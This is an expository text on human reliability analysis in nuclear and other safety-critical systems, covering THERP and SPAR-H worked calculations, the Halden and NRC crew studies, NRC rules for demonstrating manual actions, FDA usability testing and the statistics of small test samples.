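Practice can make people less vulnerable to stress. In *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (1996), Teri Saunders, James Driskell and colleagues reviewed 37 studies with 1,837 participants. In this kind of training, people learn how stress affects them, practise ways of controlling it and then rehearse under increasing pressure. The training reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress, with a correlation of about 0.30 between training and performance. That improvement is worthwhile,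 but many trained people would still perform worse under stress than when calm.

To prepare people for surprise, training needs to be varied more than it needs to be frightening. Pilots who practise varied and unpredictable scenarios are better at applying what they have learned when something unexpected happens, at least in a simulator. Fatigue is harder to train for, because practice doesn't replace sleep. A more direct remedy is to change the duty schedule or give the job to someone who is rested.

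Many crews also cope well with real emergencies. In December 2015, Yuri Malenchenko docked a Soyuz at the ISS by hand after a last-minute fault. Surveys cited by Landman and colleagues suggest that pilots are surprised fairly often on ordinary flights, usually without consequences. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, compared research findings with flights that had ended well. They argued that checklists cannot cover every failure, so safety will continue to depend on people who can solve unfamiliar problems.

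Accident reports make crews look worse than they are. If 95 of every 100 crews deal with a failure safely, investigators will mostly study the other five. But a success rate can't be calculated from the known successes either, because many crews never report a problem they handled easily. Engineers who need an error rate often estimate it for ordinary conditions and multiply it to allow for stress and fatigue.

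## Estimating the chance that an operator succeeds

Nuclear engineers call this kind of estimate human reliability analysis. It gives an operator's action a human error probability, which is the estimated chance that the operator fails at a defined task in defined conditions. Engineers use these probabilities in a plant's risk model, which traces how a first fault could combine with later ones and damage the reactor core. The model includes a probability of failure for each pump and valve, so engineers also need one for a person who has to start a pump by hand.

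The arithmetic is simple, and the following numbers are invented. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once every ten years, the automatic backup fails one time in 1,000, and the operators then fail to start a second backup one time in 100. The expected frequency of core damage is

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

or once in a million years of operation. If the operators really fail one time in ten, the accident is ten times as likely. An error in the human figure carries over in full to the result, however well engineers have tested the pumps.

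### From an action to a probability

The analyst first defines the action precisely enough for an observer to tell success from failure, usually by setting a time limit or a water level. The analyst then finds the available time and subtracts the time the equipment needs to take effect. Next, the analyst chooses a base probability for that type of task and adjusts it for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress, fatigue or poor displays that make failure more or less likely. If an accident requires several actions in a row, the analyst must also consider dependence between them, because a crew that has misread the plant once may go on misreading it.

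Much of this procedure comes from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980) circulated a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* for comment, and the final edition followed in 1983. In that edition's time-reliability curve for diagnosis, the chance that a control-room crew still hasn't identified the problem is about 0.1 at 10 minutes after the alarm, 0.01 at 20 minutes and 0.001 at 30 minutes.

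On this curve, each extra ten minutes makes failure ten times less likely. The three values also lie close to a lognormal curve with a median of about 4.6 minutes and a σ of about 0.6. Drivers' response times fit a curve of the same shape. If diagnosis times follow that curve, about one crew in a thousand takes longer than 30 minutes. Nobody had timed a thousand crews diagnosing the same accident, and the numbers came largely from expert judgement.

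In the late 1970s, Bott and Haas reported in *Safety Related Operator Action* that there was "virtually no objective data base" on how nuclear operators behave in severe accidents. Serious accidents were too rare to provide statistics. Safety analysts had concentrated on the equipment because designers had automated most of the urgent responses. Human behaviour under severe stress was also hard to measure, partly because people adapt and correct their own mistakes. Analysts therefore borrowed figures from aviation and the military, or asked people in the industry for their opinions.

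Designers at the time often followed a "ten-minute rule", under which a plant had to get through the first ten minutes of a serious event without relying on its operators. Bott and Haas found no written basis for the rule. An industry group was drafting a replacement standard that would allow more time for more severe events, so that operators could recover from the initial shock. The US regulator voted against the first draft in 1974 and suggested allowing as long as an hour.

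*Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) reports on ten simulated events run with 24 groups of operators. The groups generally responded within the times in the draft standard. The standard assumed that operators would be slower in more severe events, but the groups were not systematically slower. The limited data on omitted steps gave an error rate above 5%. *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) reviews this research and describes how the researchers compared simulator results with plant records to judge how well the results applied to real events. It also notes that an observer can't be sure whether an operator has checked a particular display. Simulator records are therefore better evidence of what operators did than of what they noticed.

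### A worked example with SPAR-H

The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis method (SPAR-H), whose manual the NRC published in 2005, is quicker to use than THERP. The analyst starts with a base error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. As Boring and Blackman explain, the analyst then multiplies the base by values for eight performance shaping factors, which typically have settings for nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance.

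Consider a crew who are exhausted and frightened, with barely enough time to work out what has failed. The multipliers for diagnosis are 10 for barely adequate time, 5 for extreme stress and 5 for degraded fitness for duty, and their product is 250. Multiplying 0.01 by 250 gives 2.5, which can't be a probability. When three or more factors make failure more likely, analysts therefore use a corrected formula:

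HEP = N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

HEP is the human error probability, N is the base and F is the product of the multipliers. For this crew,

HEP = 2.5 / (0.01 × 249 + 1) = 2.5 / 3.49 ≈ 0.72

The correction multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability. The base odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 250 gives 250 to 99, or 250 failures in every 349 attempts. If the equipment works 99.9% of the time, the chance of success is

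0.999 × (1 − 0.716) ≈ 0.28

That figure covers only the diagnosis, which corresponds roughly to the noticing and understanding parts of the formula for a successful takeover. A task that also needs a physical action has a second error probability for that action, so the chance of completing it would be lower still.

The result depends heavily on how the analyst rates the conditions:

| Conditions for the diagnosis | Human error probability | Success with 99.9% reliable equipment |
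|---|---|---|
| Barely adequate time, extreme stress, degraded fitness | 0.72 | 28% |
| The same, but stress is "high" (×2) | 0.50 | 50% |
| The same as the first row, but with nominal time (×1) | 0.25 | 75% |
| All conditions nominal | 0.01 | 99% |

Changing the stress rating from "extreme" to "high" raises the estimated chance of success from 28% to 50%. Lowering it further to nominal makes almost no difference, because only two adverse factors then remain, so the analyst multiplies without the correction and gets 0.50 again. No crew would behave like that, which shows that the formula is a convenient rule for combining judgements.

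Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent. A shortage of time often causes stress, so an analyst who applies both multipliers in full may count the same difficulty twice. Most of the multipliers trace back to THERP, so agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that either is right. The 0.72 figure is a reasonable basis for concern about this crew, but it does not come from counting failures among exhausted, frightened operators.

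### Predictions compared with real crews

The first large test of these methods used a full-scope simulator of a nuclear control room at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. According to the NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), 14 licensed crews took part. (HRA stands for human reliability analysis.) Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions, using THERP, SPAR-H and other methods. The crews did not know what would go wrong. The assessors reviewed all the predictions before they saw how the crews had done, and the Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without knowing the predictions.

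The researchers used two kinds of accident, each in an easier and a harder version, and asked the analysts to predict 15 possible failures. One accident was a burst tube in a steam generator, a large heat exchanger that carries heat away from the reactor. The crew had to identify and isolate the damaged generator within a time limit. In the easier version, 13 of the 14 crews did so, and the other finished late. In the harder version, a steam pipe had also broken and the radiation readings that would normally reveal a burst tube were missing. All 14 crews still isolated the generator, but seven finished late.

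In the other accident, the steam generators lost their water supply and began to boil dry. Under the procedure, crews were to start an emergency cooling method, called bleed and feed, when the water level in two of the three generators fell below 12%. In the harder version, two of the three gauges were faulty and kept reading above 12%, so the displays never showed that the condition had been met. Seven of the ten crews with usable results started bleed and feed too late.

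The three successes were less impressive than they sound. Two of those crews had let the pressure in the reactor rise through their own earlier actions, which happened to meet a different condition for starting the cooling. The third did spot the false readings, but it had more time to do so because it had been slow with an earlier step. Crews that recognised the need for emergency cooling had enough time to start it, so a curve based on time alone would have missed the main difficulty. (The experiment also left out one operator who would normally have been on duty, which added to everyone's workload.)

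The NRC found that analysts' predictions for the same action varied widely. Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each action, the rest differed by up to a factor of about 100 for the burst tube and by a factor of ten or slightly more for the lost water supply. Many analysts underestimated the chance of failure for the hardest actions. Most put the chance of missing the faulty gauges above 0.1, which is a serious warning, but 70% of the crews failed.

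No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low, so a regulator can't correct them by multiplying every result by the same number, or choose a method because it is supposed to be cautious.

Some of the underestimates arose because analysts assumed that once a crew had opened the right emergency procedure, it would follow the steps and reach the right result. One team left diagnosis out of its calculation for the burst tube. But the crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition while they followed the procedure, and they did so in very different ways. Other analysts described the difficulties correctly but did not raise the probability of failure to match.

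Teams also overestimated the chance of failure. THERP's rule for dependence assigns a higher probability to a second failure after a first, so most teams expected many of the crews that missed the faulty gauges to also miss their last chance to prevent core damage. All seven of those crews started the cooling in time, one with a minute to spare. By then they had 25 more minutes of information, and the gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made it much more obvious that they were faulty.

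### How much a few crews can show

The number of crews limits how well the experiment can check the predictions. If k out of n crews fail and the researcher starts with almost no assumption about the failure rate, one standard estimate is

average failure probability = (k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

Seven failures among ten crews give an estimated failure probability of 0.68. No failures among 14 crews give an estimate of 0.03, but the 90% range runs from about 0.0001 to 0.13, so the result fits both a prediction of one failure in 5,000 and a prediction of one in ten. The experiment can therefore expose predictions that are far too low for a hard task, but it is a poor check on the small probabilities that appear most often in a risk model.

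The researchers therefore gave more weight to other evidence, including near misses and what the crews found confusing. They ranked the actions by difficulty and compared that ranking with the predictions. Taken together, the predictions mostly followed the observed order for the burst tube, at least for the harder actions. But individual analysts often got the order wrong, and some gave nearly the same probability to very easy and very hard tasks.

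### Analysts using the same method

Nearly all the teams in the Halden study used different methods, so it was hard to tell whether the methods or the people had caused the disagreement. The NRC then ran a follow-up at a US plant, in which nine teams used four methods, with at least two teams per method. The analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers, which analysts in the Halden study could not do.

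The predictions were closer together this time and generally followed the observed order of difficulty. The visits may have helped, but the analysts may also have learned from the first study, since some had taken part in it and most knew its results. Only four crews took part, and by the formula above, four successes out of four still give an estimated failure probability of 0.1.

Teams using the same method still disagreed. They divided the task into different steps, estimated different times and chose different factors to represent the same difficulty. Only some gave crews credit for correcting their own mistakes. Even when two teams reached a similar overall estimate, they sometimes disagreed about whether the crew was more likely to fail at diagnosing the problem or at carrying out the action. A plant's managers would improve the displays in the first case and the controls or the training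 in the second.

### IDHEAS and simulator databases

The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, the US power industry's research body, responded by developing the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017) described a version for accidents that begin while a reactor is producing power. The analyst considers specific ways a crew could fail, such as misreading an instrument or dismissing a correct reading. For each one, the analyst follows a decision tree of questions about the conditions that would make that failure likely, and each path through the tree leads to a probability. This should make it easier for another analyst to check the reasons for an estimate.

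Later versions of IDHEAS separate the chance of running out of time from the chance of making a mistake:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P(too late)) × (1 − P(mistake with enough time))

Analysts estimate the chance that a crew runs out of time by comparing the range of required times with the range of available times. If 12% of crews would be too late and 10% would make a mistake even with enough time, the total chance of failure is about 21%. This method is clearer than multiplying a base rate by ten for "barely adequate" time, because the analyst has to say how long the work takes and how much that varies. But many of the underlying probabilities still rest on expert judgement, so a clearer procedure can lead analysts to agree on a wrong estimate.

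Organisations also now collect much more simulator data. The NRC's SACADA database records how crews perform in their regular training, and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute runs a similar programme, HuREX. In *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, Bye (2018) asked whether data could replace the methods. That seems possible for common errors, such as skipping a step in a familiar procedure, because thousands of training sessions include the same kinds of step. It is much less likely to be possible for rare combinations of faults or the effects of real fear. Operators in training also expect something to go wrong, so the databases probably understate how long it takes to notice a failure during an uneventful shift.

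### Whether a rough ranking is enough

Critics of human reliability analysis say its precision is misleading. Analysts start with a base rate that often comes from judgement, adjust it with multipliers that also depend on judgement, and report the result for an accident that almost nobody has experienced. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* puts the spread of results at "close to three digits", or a factor of nearly 1,000. That is larger than the NRC's figure, perhaps because the NRC set aside the extremes. The paper also concludes that the quality of an analysis depends largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience.

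The usual reply is that engineers mostly need to know which actions are most likely to fail, and they can rank those without exact figures. Suppose every estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. An action with an estimated failure probability of 0.5 would still be more likely to fail than one estimated at 0.001, because the true probability would be at least 0.05 for the first and at most 0.01 for the second. But an analyst could not tell which of two actions estimated at 0.02 and 0.01 was more likely to fail.

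This is a good defence of rankings with large gaps, but the Halden results make it a weaker defence of any single analysis. The combined predictions ranked the harder burst-tube actions fairly well, but individual teams often did not, and a plant that pays for one analysis gets only one team's ranking. A second, independent analysis would be a sensible precaution, especially for an action that the first team rated as easy.

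A ranking also can't show whether a fallback is safe enough to rely on, because it only compares the operators' action with other parts of the system, which may all be very safe or all be dangerous. To claim that operators will fail less than once in 1,000 emergencies, a designer needs an absolute probability, and these methods are least well tested at probabilities that low.

Analysts' descriptions of how a crew might fail may be more useful than their probability estimates. At Halden, teams of analysts that concentrated on how a crew might fail often predicted what the crews went on to do, though their probabilities were not reliably better. An engineer who learns that two faulty gauges can hide the signal to start emergency cooling can change the procedure or add the case to crew training, whether the chance of failure is 0.1 or 0.7.

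## Testing the operator and the system together

Estimates of operator error vary so much between analysts that regulators often want to see operators perform the task. NUREG-1852, the NRC's 2007 guide to manual actions during fires, describes one way to test this. One crew's demonstration can show that an action is feasible. To show that other crews could repeat it reliably, the plant must also have more time available than the demonstration took.

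### Demonstrating a manual action

The plant chooses one established crew at random. Managers should not limit the choice to crews fresh from training, or gather the keys and ladders beforehand. Ideally the test begins in the training simulator, where the control-room crew sees signs of a fire, works out where it is, finds the right procedure and summons the people who will go to the equipment. Those people start from where they normally work, which may be the far side of the site. They wear breathing masks if they would need them in a real fire, and keep them on when they talk to each other. Observers time everything from the first sign of fire to the final check that the action has worked.

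The NRC distinguishes preventive actions, which staff take as soon as they know where the fire is, from reactive ones, which they take after equipment malfunctions. Because a fire can cause a malfunction at any moment, the plant has to assume that a reactive action will be needed when the crew has the least time to complete it. A fire may also affect equipment before staff finish a preventive action. If it might close a valve before a worker has cut the valve's power, the demonstration has to include the time needed to find the valve and reopen it.

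If the crew can't finish in time, the plant can move the tools closer or send more people, and then try again. If that fails, the NRC expects the plant to rely on something else, such as a fire barrier. Complicated actions need repeat demonstrations, but the agency thought it might be impractical for every crew to do one each year. One crew can therefore represent the others, and the spare time has to be long enough to allow for differences between crews.

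### Doubling the demonstrated time

In spring 2004 the NRC asked six specialists in areas such as risk, plant operation and fire how much spare time would be enough to meet a goal like 95% confidence that a crew would fail no more than 1% of the time. A literature search had found no directly applicable data, so the panel worked through imagined cases.

In the first case, a worker pulls fuses to stop a fire from opening pressure relief valves. The demonstration takes nine minutes, and the worker has 20 available. Answering separately, the experts added between one and 30 minutes to the demonstrated time. After comparing their reasons, they added between nine and 18. The table shows their totals as multiples of the demonstrated time.

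| Imagined action | Demonstrated time | Experts' multiples |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the fuses before the valves open, first answers | 9 min | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| The same, after discussion | 9 min | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Pull the fuses after the valves open | 4.5 min | 2.1 to 6.6 |
| Rearrange a cooling system | 24 min | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| The same, after the fire has closed three valves | 32 min | 1.3 to 1.9 |

The panel settled on a factor of at least two, so an action that took nine minutes would need at least 18 minutes available. The shorter tasks got the larger multiples, presumably because a delay such as a locked door adds about as much time to a short task as to a long one. A single factor may therefore be generous for long tasks and too small for short ones. The panel's agreement after discussion is also weaker evidence than six separate answers would have been, because one dominant member can sway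 a panel, as the NRC itself warns.

The earlier lognormal example gives a rough check. With a σ of 0.6, about 12% of operators were still too late after twice the median time. If the demonstrated time is the median for all crews, σ would have to be about 0.3 or less for only 1% to be too late after twice that time. A σ that low is possible for a long task, because quick and slow steps partly cancel out, but the demonstration crew may have been faster than most. The panel's figure depended on plants building pessimistic assumptions into both the demonstration and the available time.

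The NRC had wanted the figure for a new regulation, which it later abandoned. The guide includes the panel's work as an illustration and says that plants do not always have to show a factor of two.

### Industry's objections

The Nuclear Energy Institute (the industry's trade body) and a group of reactor owners complained that the guide piled one pessimistic assumption on another. They said plants already assumed a severe fire that spread unchecked, and now had to assume a slow crew as well. The NRC replied that these uncertainties were real. It also pointed out that a worst-case fire shortens the available time, whereas the margin allows for a longer required time. Adding both counts the same problem twice only if the demonstration already included the delays that the margin is meant to cover.

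The reactor owners also said that nobody could list every possible delay, because they would have to consider every locked door, stiff valve and radio with a flat battery. The NRC answered that owners could choose one pessimistic value for each kind of delay, such as the longest time anyone would need to fetch a key, and use it for most actions. It agreed that they could ignore unlikely temporary conditions.

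Another complaint was that the guide required more of operators in a fire than in other emergencies. The NRC replied that without a barrier, one fire could damage both sets of safety equipment, and the manual action would then have to work. This seems a good reason for a stricter test. Operators used manual actions to shut down Browns Ferry during the 1975 fire, but the NRC considers such actions generally less reliable than barriers.

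The trade body also argued that licensing already ensures operators are competent, so plants should not have to allow for differences between them. The NRC replied that people vary even when they meet the standard. Two operators who exceed the minimum for a licence can still take very different times to put on a mask and find a valve.

The institute wanted definite pass criteria too, although the industry had earlier objected to a single time margin. The NRC chose a flexible approach, in which a plant that stages a more realistic demonstration can add less time afterwards than one that tests in ideal conditions. This rewards realism, but leaves room for argument over how many minutes each realistic feature is worth.

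### Validating a control room

A fire demonstration tests one planned action, while a test of a new control room must show whether crews can run the whole plant from it. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of the agency's plan for reviewing licence applications, has reviewers assess designs against the 12 elements of another guide, NUREG-0711. Integrated system validation, the test of people and equipment together, comes late in the process, after engineers have checked the displays and controls against their specifications.

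Crews of plant staff work through events in a simulator that reproduces the control room and the plant's behaviour as fully as possible. The designers should not take part or pick crews known to be unusually good. The scenarios include normal operation, failed instruments and serious accidents, along with the manual actions that matter most to safety. Some should be deliberately difficult, with a heavy workload or misleading indications. NUREG-0711, as quoted by the NRC, also calls for tests with the minimum shift and during shift handovers.

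Before the test, the applicant decides which measures will determine whether the design passes, such as keeping the reactor within its limits and completing an important action on time. Other measures, such as workload and situation awareness, help explain the result. If a crew fails a pass-or-fail measure, the applicant has to find out why and resolve the problem before treating the design as validated. Serious confusion among the crew also needs attention, even if they succeed.

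The choice of scenarios limits what passing a test can prove. At Halden, a validation that used only the easier loss-of-feedwater scenario would have missed the trouble crews had when two gauges stuck. Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX similarly left out the faulty sensor and the alerts it would cause. People from outside the design team should therefore help choose the scenarios, and the designers should not see the final list until they have finished the displays and procedures.

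### Medical devices and the causes of error

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2016 guidance on human factors in medical devices focuses on critical tasks, meaning those that could seriously harm someone if a user did them wrongly or not at all. The manufacturer has people from each intended user group carry out these tasks with the final design, in realistic conditions and without help. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants per group, so an emergency injector meant for patients, parents and school nurses might need 45.

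Participants should not be the manufacturer's employees, and should get only the training that real users would get. Some time has to pass between training and testing so that people can begin to forget. The FDA accepts a break of about an hour in some cases, which seems short for a device that may go unused for a year. The agency suggests a day or more where forgetting could be dangerous.

The guidance sets no acceptable error rate. One error that could kill a patient can matter more than ten that waste time. Observers record errors, near misses and visible difficulties, and then ask the participants what they were thinking. If three people hold an injector upside down, the manufacturer has to find out whether the cap, the label or some earlier experience caused the mistake, and then decide whether a design change would reduce the risk.

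Some mistakes don't show up in what people do, so the FDA also suggests questions that test whether people understand the instructions. On the *John S McCain*, an examiner who asked the helmsman where the emergency button would transfer control of the steering would have found his misunderstanding without staging an emergency. The main strength of the FDA's approach is that a small test can find a cause of error and suggest a remedy, even when it is far too small to measure how often the error will happen.

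### What a small sample proves

Suppose that a fallback fails with probability p each time an operator uses it, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

95% upper limit on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than this limit, a perfect record would happen less than one time in 20. The table also shows how likely a test is to reveal a problem at least once.

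| Independent trials | Upper limit if nobody fails | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 1 user in 10 | Chance of seeing one that affects 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% | 1% |
| 15 | 18% | 79% | 14% |
| 59 | 5% | 99.8% | 45% |
| 299 | 1% | almost 100% | 95% |

Fifteen successes out of 15 are therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in five. A single failure among the 15 raises the upper limit to about 28%. Fifteen participants are a sensible number for finding common problems, which is how the FDA uses it. The agency's guidance cites a 2003 experiment by Laura Faulkner in which random groups of 15 people found at least 90% of the known problems in a piece of software. But the known problems were those that 60 people had run into between them, so the experiment provides little evidence about an error that one nurse in 500 would make.

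The NRC's panel used an example goal of 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1%, which would take 299 successes in a row to show. The fire guide calls for one demonstration, so the rest of the evidence has to come from the margin and the analysis of conditions, both of which depend on judgement.

Timing the crews gives more information than recording only whether they passed. Suppose 15 crews have a median time of 10 minutes, the standard deviation of the log times is 0.3, and 30 minutes are available. Under a lognormal curve, the chance of a crew being late would be about one in 8,000. That figure holds only if every future crew's time follows the same curve, and the time of a crew that misreads the fault and starts on the wrong procedure does not. If one crew in ten makes this mistake, there is about a 21% chance that none of the 15 crews in the test will make it.

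### Several trials with the same crew

A plant may have only five or six crews, so testers are tempted to run each one several times. These extra trials count for less. A crew that communicates well will probably do so every time, and one that misunderstands a display may misread it in every scenario. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

effective trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

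Here m is the number of trials per crew, and ρ measures how similar results from the same crew are, from 0 (no more similar than results from different crews) to 1 (identical).

Suppose ten crews each complete six trials without a failure. If all 60 trials were independent, the upper limit would be about 5%. With an invented ρ of 0.5, they count as about 17, and the limit rises to roughly 16%. If each crew always performed in exactly the same way, the 60 trials would be worth ten, and the limit would be 26%. (Putting an effective sample size into the formula for a perfect record is an approximation, but it shows how much repetition can mislead.)

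Repetition also teaches the crew what to expect. Varying the scenarios reduces this effect but means fewer crews face each one. If five crews each work through 12 scenarios, they produce 60 runs, but only five crews have attempted any particular emergency.

A plant that tests all of its crews doesn't have to judge one crew by another's results, but it still can't be sure how each crew would do on a worse day or after months without practice.

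### What the people in a test know

Even 299 trials can give the wrong answer if the conditions are too easy. Participants in a simulator know that something will go wrong because the session was arranged to test them. In 1971 Gunnar Johansson and Kåre Rumar measured how quickly drivers braked on hearing a sound they were expecting. They then tested a few drivers with signals that came without warning, and estimated that surprise made responses about 1.35 times as long. But this ratio for braking can't be applied to a crew diagnosing a reactor fault. In the stall experiment with airline pilots, surprise roughly doubled the average time to the first response.

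Participants also know they will not be hurt, although an examination can cause a different sort of stress when their licence depends on it. Being watched may make people more careful than usual or more nervous. Tests more clearly understate the effects of fatigue, because they normally take place during the day with people who have slept.

### Unannounced drills and night shifts

An unannounced drill removes at least some of the forewarning. US fire regulations require one each year for every shift's fire brigade at older nuclear plants, and the planners must keep it secret until it starts. Each brigade must also have at least one drill a year on a back shift, in the evening or at night. The NRC used the brigades' training as a model for practising manual actions, but its fire guide does not call for unannounced demonstrations.

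A drill in a working plant can't include every part of an emergency. The reactor owners told the NRC that their fire brigades face real flames only at separate training grounds. When operators have to mime turning a valve, the plant can test in two parts. A surprise drill shows whether the crew notices the signal, finds the procedure and reaches the valve, and a second test during a shutdown shows how long the valve takes to turn. The plant can then add the times, but the total leaves out the effect of arriving at the valve tired and out of breath.

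A night drill tests the combined effect of tiredness and low staffing, because plants often have their fewest staff on duty then. Hospital records suggest how large such a combined effect can be. In 2008 Mary Ann Peberdy and colleagues reported that 14.7% of patients whose hearts stopped in US hospitals at night survived to leave hospital, compared with 19.8% of those whose hearts stopped during the day or evening. This comparison can't separate the effects of tired staff, fewer staff and delays in finding patients. A night drill can't separate tiredness from low staffing either, but a plant needs to test them together to know whether its fallback works at night.

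Unannounced drills can also be dangerous. On 13 January 2018, a supervisor finishing the night shift at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unannounced missile-warning drill as the day shift arrived. According to the Federal Communications Commission's investigation, the incoming supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing staff, so nobody properly supervised the day shift. The recorded message included the word "exercise" several times, but also "this is not a drill". One officer believed it and sent a live alert to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send those phones a correction. The drill exposed real weaknesses, including software that let one person send an alert, but a practice console disconnected from the live system could have exposed that flaw without frightening the public.

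Organisers can reduce these risks by telling staff that drills will happen without saying when, and by giving one person the authority to stop a drill. Another crew has to be ready to handle a real emergency during the drill. Testing people who are already working at night is reasonable, but keeping people awake for a drill and then letting them drive home is much harder to justify. Staff are also more likely to admit what confused them if managers don't use the results to punish individuals.

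### Combining failures

Testers can make a scenario harder by adding a second fault, as the Halden researchers did, but they can't test every combination. Twenty possible faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three.

The reactor owners reminded the NRC that its earlier guidance did not require plants to assume a worst-case fire at the same time as an unrelated failure. That is sensible for unlikely faults with separate causes, because they rarely coincide, but it does not justify leaving out faults that share a cause. A fire can fill a corridor with smoke, jam an electrically controlled door and give the control room a false reading, all within a few minutes. Testers who can test only a few combinations of faults should start with those that a single event could produce.

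### Planting test items in live work

Airports can test baggage screeners thousands of times while they work. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. It then displays a message telling the screener that the picture was a test and whether they caught it. The screener doesn't know when the next test will come, and may be tired, bored or under pressure from a queue when it does.

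These tests are especially useful because people are bad at finding rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. An examination in which half the bags hold a weapon would therefore make screeners look much better than they are at work. Planted images can appear far less often, but still much more often than real bombs. They probably help screeners stay alert, so an airport that stopped planting them could not assume that its screeners would still perform as well as the tests showed.

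Planted items also produce larger samples. A screener who finds 90 out of 100 has a true detection rate of roughly 83% to 94%, if the images are equally hard and the results independent. Testers need to replace the images regularly, because screeners will come to recognise them. Real weapons may also look different from those in the images.

High scores on planted images don't show that the whole checkpoint works, because a screener could find nearly every planted image while a colleague missed something under a passenger's clothes. In 2015 ABC News reported that US government investigators had carried banned items through airport security in 67 of 70 undercover tests, which covered body scanners and hand searches as well as X-ray screening. The investigators knew how the system worked and could look for its weak points, so the figure is not an estimate of how often an ordinary criminal would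 succeed.

The method suits work in which people judge a steady stream of items and someone can withdraw a false one before it does harm. Airport software can identify a planted image as a test before anyone opens the bag. Planting a fault safely in an aircraft or a reactor is much harder, because the operator may act on it at once or dismiss the next real fault as another test.

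## Whether to keep a manual fallback

Few organisations could test hundreds of crews in a simulator, so designers often have to decide what to do about a manual fallback when no one has shown that operators can use it reliably. They can make the task easier, give operators more time, automate the fallback, or change the system so that it reaches a safe state by itself.

Giving drivers more time or an easier task can greatly reduce late responses. In the invented example of drivers with a median response of 5 seconds, about 12% were too late when they had 10 seconds. Doubling the available time cuts that to about 1%. Reducing the median response to 3 seconds, perhaps with a clearer display, cuts it to about 2% with the original 10 seconds. Neither change helps if a driver has fallen asleep and never responds, so an automated car has to be able to stop itself.

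Automating the fallback means the operator no longer has to act urgently, but the new equipment can fail too, sometimes for the same reason as the old. In its standard for spacecraft rated to carry people, NASA warns that identical backups may be useless when a system fails in conditions nobody anticipated. Even backups of different designs can fail together if something cuts a conduit that carries all their power cables.

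NASA combines these approaches during launch. A failing rocket may leave a person too little time to react, so the spacecraft has to detect an impending disaster and start an abort automatically. The crew and ground controllers can also start one, because they may have information that the automatic system lacks. When an uncrewed ship approaches a crewed one, the crew must at least be able to tell it to hold, continue or break away. Those commands are much easier to use correctly than the hand controls Tsibliyev used to steer a cargo ship towards *Mir*.

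### Which actions a safety analysis can count on

Nuclear designers decide whether to assign a task to a person or a machine partly by how much time is available. Analysts "credit" an operator's action when their safety analysis relies on it to control an accident. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1994) sets the minimum time that a plant's design must allow before an analyst can credit an action. The standard covers safety-related actions after events that shut the reactor down automatically.

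The designer works out how long the plant can go without the action and compares that time with the minimum. In an invented example, a tank supplies cooling water for 12 minutes after a pipe breaks, and then somebody has to switch the pumps to another source. If the minimum for this event is 20 minutes, the designer can't rely on the operators and has to either automate the switch or fit a tank that lasts 25 minutes and leave the switch to them. The standard is meant to help designers identify changes of this kind.

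A crew that could make the switch in three minutes still gets no credit if the design allows only 12 minutes. This rule protects the plant even when its slowest crew is on shift. A similar rule for aircraft might have stopped Boeing from relying on pilots to respond in about four seconds. ANS did not intend the minimum times as targets for procedures or training, so operators should act sooner when they can.

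A minimum time does not protect against failures that have other causes, such as the trouble the Halden crews had with two faulty gauges.

The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), has a wider scope and applies to any manual action with a time limit that a plant relies on in its design-basis accidents (the ones it must be built to withstand) or elsewhere in the basis for its licence. It also covers more of the plant's life than the 1994 edition, which was mainly a tool for designers. It sets out how to identify these actions, calculate their time limits, validate them, and keep track of them. The stated scope no longer mentions choosing between manual and automatic action.

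Tracking is a useful addition because a time limit can become wrong even without changes to the control room. If a plant raises its power output, water may boil away faster and leave operators less time. A new security door on the way to a valve lengthens the time they need to reach it. A calculation from the original design would not account for either change.

### A reactor that cools itself for three days

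The Westinghouse AP1000, a reactor now running in the United States and China, largely removes the need for operators to act early. If normal cooling stops, valves open and hot water from the reactor circulates by natural convection through a heat exchanger in a large tank inside the steel containment vessel that surrounds the reactor. The tank's water eventually boils, and the steam condenses on the vessel's inner wall and runs back into the tank. Water from another tank on the roof flows down the outside of the vessel by gravity and carries the heat away as it evaporates.

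The design needs no operator action and no mains or diesel power for 72 hours after a design-basis accident, though some valves and instruments depend on batteries. After that, people have to refill the roof tank. The plant has water, pumps and small generators on site to cover about four more days, and then needs outside supplies. The spent fuel pool, which holds used fuel under water, also eventually needs topping up.

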